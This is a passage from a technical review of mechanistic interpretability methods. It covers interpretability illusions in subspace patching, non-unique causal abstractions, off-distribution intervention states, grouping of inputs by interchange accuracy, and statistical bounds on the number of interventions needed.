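| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the Name Movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

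The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part that shouldn't matter is removed. Replacing the whole MLP activation has a slight effect the opposite way. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Everything earlier layers contribute at a position goes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights, which is hard to explain if the direction represents something the MLP learned.

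Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so an accurate representation may well include such directions. Their example is the three-unit network, where the part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the unit that everyone agrees carries $x$.

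This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen their case, but the output then becomes 5, and the third unit passes. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit. The check can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues' broader criticism of the check holds here. Makelov and colleagues already call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. But they argue that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

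Wu and colleagues also object that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find any structure, given that GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had preferred the logit difference because several components may share a signal, and three components with effects this large would together change the answer. But on this evidence, IIA, which counts predicted answers, was the safer score. Anyone relying on it would have dismissed the MLP direction, which looked important under a recovery-style score of 47%.

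IIA might not always give this protection. In a second experiment, on GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that learned directions did change the model's answers about facts, but the effect again disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that can't affect the output. They also show that ROME's edits can work through a similar dormant route. They approximated the edits with interventions on single directions, and after they removed the ineffective part of each direction, every intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the false answer's probability. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing found little.

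The problem affects any patch of part of an activation, whether or not the researcher has a high-level model. Patching a component's whole activation avoids this particular mechanism, as the first two units of the small network show. But the researcher may still patch one of two components whose effects normally cancel without patching the other.

### Several algorithms that all pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles out one of them. According to Sutter and colleagues, the paper shows that many algorithms can be aligned to the same network.

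These tests can mislead even without a learned map. Take a network whose three hidden units hold $x$, $y$ and $z$, and whose output adds all three in one step. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, and that the first two units together hold this sum. Copying those units' values from a run on (4, 5, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. A second hypothesis is that the network first adds $y$ and $z$, and that the last two units hold their sum. Copying those units instead gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, also as predicted. Both hypotheses reach 100% accuracy over all pairs of inputs, and so does a third in which the network first adds $x$ and $z$.

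All three are correct abstractions, since the output depends on any two of the digits only through their sum. It would be a mistake to assume that the network's steps follow the same order as the algorithm's. Searching inside the aligned site can expose this mistake, as it did in the study of entailment where the site turned out to hold both words. Here, copying the first unit alone changes the output to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so the site holds $x$ separately and not just $x + y$.

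Some algorithms that pass on the same network are compatible with each other. A network that computes both equalities in the hierarchical equality task also fits a coarser algorithm that has a variable only for the first. The alignment can be ambiguous too. In the three-unit network that returns its input, two different directions pass the test for carrying $x$. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing $x$ as $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways.

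Non-unique results are a bigger problem for tests against a high-level model than for plain patching. In plain patching, two different sets of heads may both restore a behaviour, and both findings can be true. But if two algorithms describe different sequences of steps, a researcher who wants to know which one the network follows needs a test for which the algorithms predict different results.

### States the network never reaches

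Combining parts of two activations can produce a state that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all natural states of some class lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that some swap of coordinates will leave the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes.

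They also measured this divergence for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to represent activations with a few active features), and a version of distributed alignment search that also learns the size of the subspace. For each method, the altered states were further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from one another, though this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

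Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the computation those claims are about. For example, changing a direction that the next matrix ignores can't alter that matrix's output. A divergence can also be harmless when a later step uses only the sign of a value. If the value is normally large whenever a second variable is large, a swap may combine a small positive value with a large second variable. The network would never produce that pair without the swap, but it behaves as it would with a large positive value.

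Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect a matrix's output can still alter the individual products that add up to that output, so it could mislead someone studying those products. A researcher who wants to show that a direction has no influence has to alter that direction deliberately.

Grant and colleagues call other divergences pernicious. They build a network that outputs class A whenever the sum of three units is above zero. Natural examples of class A activate the first or the second unit, and natural examples of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one example of B turns on only the third unit, which no natural example activates. The network now outputs "A", as the researcher hoped, but through a unit that it never uses for natural examples of A. In an extended version of the network,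 the same altered state produces "A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third class that no natural state would produce there. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss this.

One remedy is to train the alignment with a penalty for altered states that are far from natural states with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues used a modified version of the penalty as the only training objective. Divergence along the relevant dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training, and IIA was above 99% with both. The alignment with less divergence did better on a separate group of classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no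 general method for deciding which divergences are harmful.

All of this also applies to plain patching. Even without a high-level model, swapping individual neurons can produce unnatural states, as can multiplying a feature's value by 15, which was done in some experiments that Grant and colleagues cite. Even when a patch copies a whole natural activation, that activation may never naturally occur together with the rest of the run. Writing down an algorithm doesn't help, because the hidden pathway may give the answer the algorithm predicts.

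### Averages over different kinds of input

An intermediate IIA could mean either that the hypothesis is slightly wrong for every input or that it is right for some kinds of input and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by dividing the inputs into groups. They connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Geiger and colleagues did something similar with BERT in 2020.

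In their first experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate ($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$, where each $o_i$ is a simple comparison that is true half the time. The hypothesis that a certain site holds the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. But the inputs fell into two groups, and swaps worked within each group and mostly failed between them, so the 78% did not mean that the hypothesis was roughly correct. One group contained the inputs where $o_1$ and $o_2$ were both true. The other contained the rest, for which the final answer was the same as $o_3$.

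The site apparently held only $o_3$. If it did, and the three comparisons were independent, a swap would fail only when the source's $o_3$ is false and the inputs come from different groups. This happens in 3 of 16 cases, which would give an IIA of 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues observed. A hypothesis about the wrong variable can therefore score around 80%.

Li and colleagues then added a variable for "$o_1$ and $o_2$", found a site where it passed almost perfectly, and repeated the process to separate $o_1$ from $o_2$. They conclude that the network uses this formula and not the equivalent ($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$). But as the three orders of addition show, success for one formula doesn't exclude another. One would also have to look for the second formula's intermediate values and fail to find them.

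The other two experiments used pretrained models. In one, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered questions about one of ten short statements in its prompt, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, and these mostly involved the first three statements and the last. Restricting new inputs to those positions gave an IIA of 90%. Selecting inputs with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98%, so the boundary between inputs that fit the hypothesis and inputs that don't is not specific to the original sample.

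In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are weak evidence because the predicted answer after a swap between two English-speaking cities is still English, so a subspace with no influence would also pass. The same is true of the logic inputs where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true, because the answer there is always "true". A high score within a group is informative only if some of the swaps were supposed to change the answer.

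Average recovery scores can hide the same kind of difference between prompts, so it helps to look at them by type of input too.

### The number and choice of interventions

Most studies test a sample of the possible swaps, so the reported score is only an estimate. Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far off it may be. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, the tests are independent, and the researcher fixes their number $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured average is within

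$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. To know the score to within 2 percentage points, the researcher needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0008} \approx 4{,}611.1,$$

which means 4,612 interventions. Halving the margin to 1 point takes about 18,400. Building thousands of pairs from a hundred prompts wouldn't satisfy the formula, because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent.

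Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound because it assumes nothing about how much the scores vary. Prakash and colleagues found that late patches gave the predicted answer in all 80 of their cases. If those cases are a random sample, the inequality gives a lower limit of about 85% for the true rate, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives about 95.5%.

The formula is also not valid if a researcher watches the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee gives a version that remains valid under constant checking, but its margin after 4,612 tests is about 4.8 points instead of 2. A method that adapts to the observed variation needs far fewer tests. For one compressed network, it took 64 tests to establish agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method.

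Searching for the best site requires a further correction, because the highest score may be due to chance. The study of BERT had 36 candidate sites. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, divided equally among them, each site would need about 9,100 tests for the same 2-point margin.

A larger sample can't correct for a poor choice of interventions. Asiaee compared two ways of reducing a layer of 512 units to 128. One merged units by a fitted formula, and the other kept the units whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the merged network agreed with the original in 95.6% of tests and the other in 91.7%. At 50%, the figures were 48.3% and 49.3%, so the merged network no longer had an advantage. The score also depended on how agreement was measured. In a comparison at 50%, counting matching answers gave 0.674, while a measure based on the full set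 of probabilities gave 0.578, a difference larger than sampling error could explain.

The same formulas apply to recovery scores, and Asiaee uses them for both. They show how precisely a study has measured its chosen score, but not whether the proposed algorithm is the right one. A researcher could very precisely measure an IIA near 100% even for a randomly initialized Pythia model.

### When a high IIA says more

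A high IIA is more informative than a high recovery score if the test could have exposed a wrong hypothesis. For that, many of the predicted answers should differ from the ordinary answer to the base input, some should match neither input's ordinary answer, and rival algorithms should predict different answers for some of the swaps.

If the researcher learned the alignment from data, it should work on names and sentences that weren't in the training data, and the same search should fail on a network with random weights. When the patch replaces only part of an activation, the researcher should check whether the effect depends on directions that can't normally influence the output, and whether the altered activations resemble those the network produces without intervention. The score should stay high for each important type of input. The researcher should choose the interventions before seeing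 the results and run enough of them to support the claimed precision.

The pointer test by Prakash and colleagues meets several of these conditions, since it required no trained alignment map and its predicted answer was wrong for both stories. Even with a small set of stories, it is better evidence of how the model finds its answer than the high recovery score of the three Name Movers is of how GPT-2 small chooses a name.
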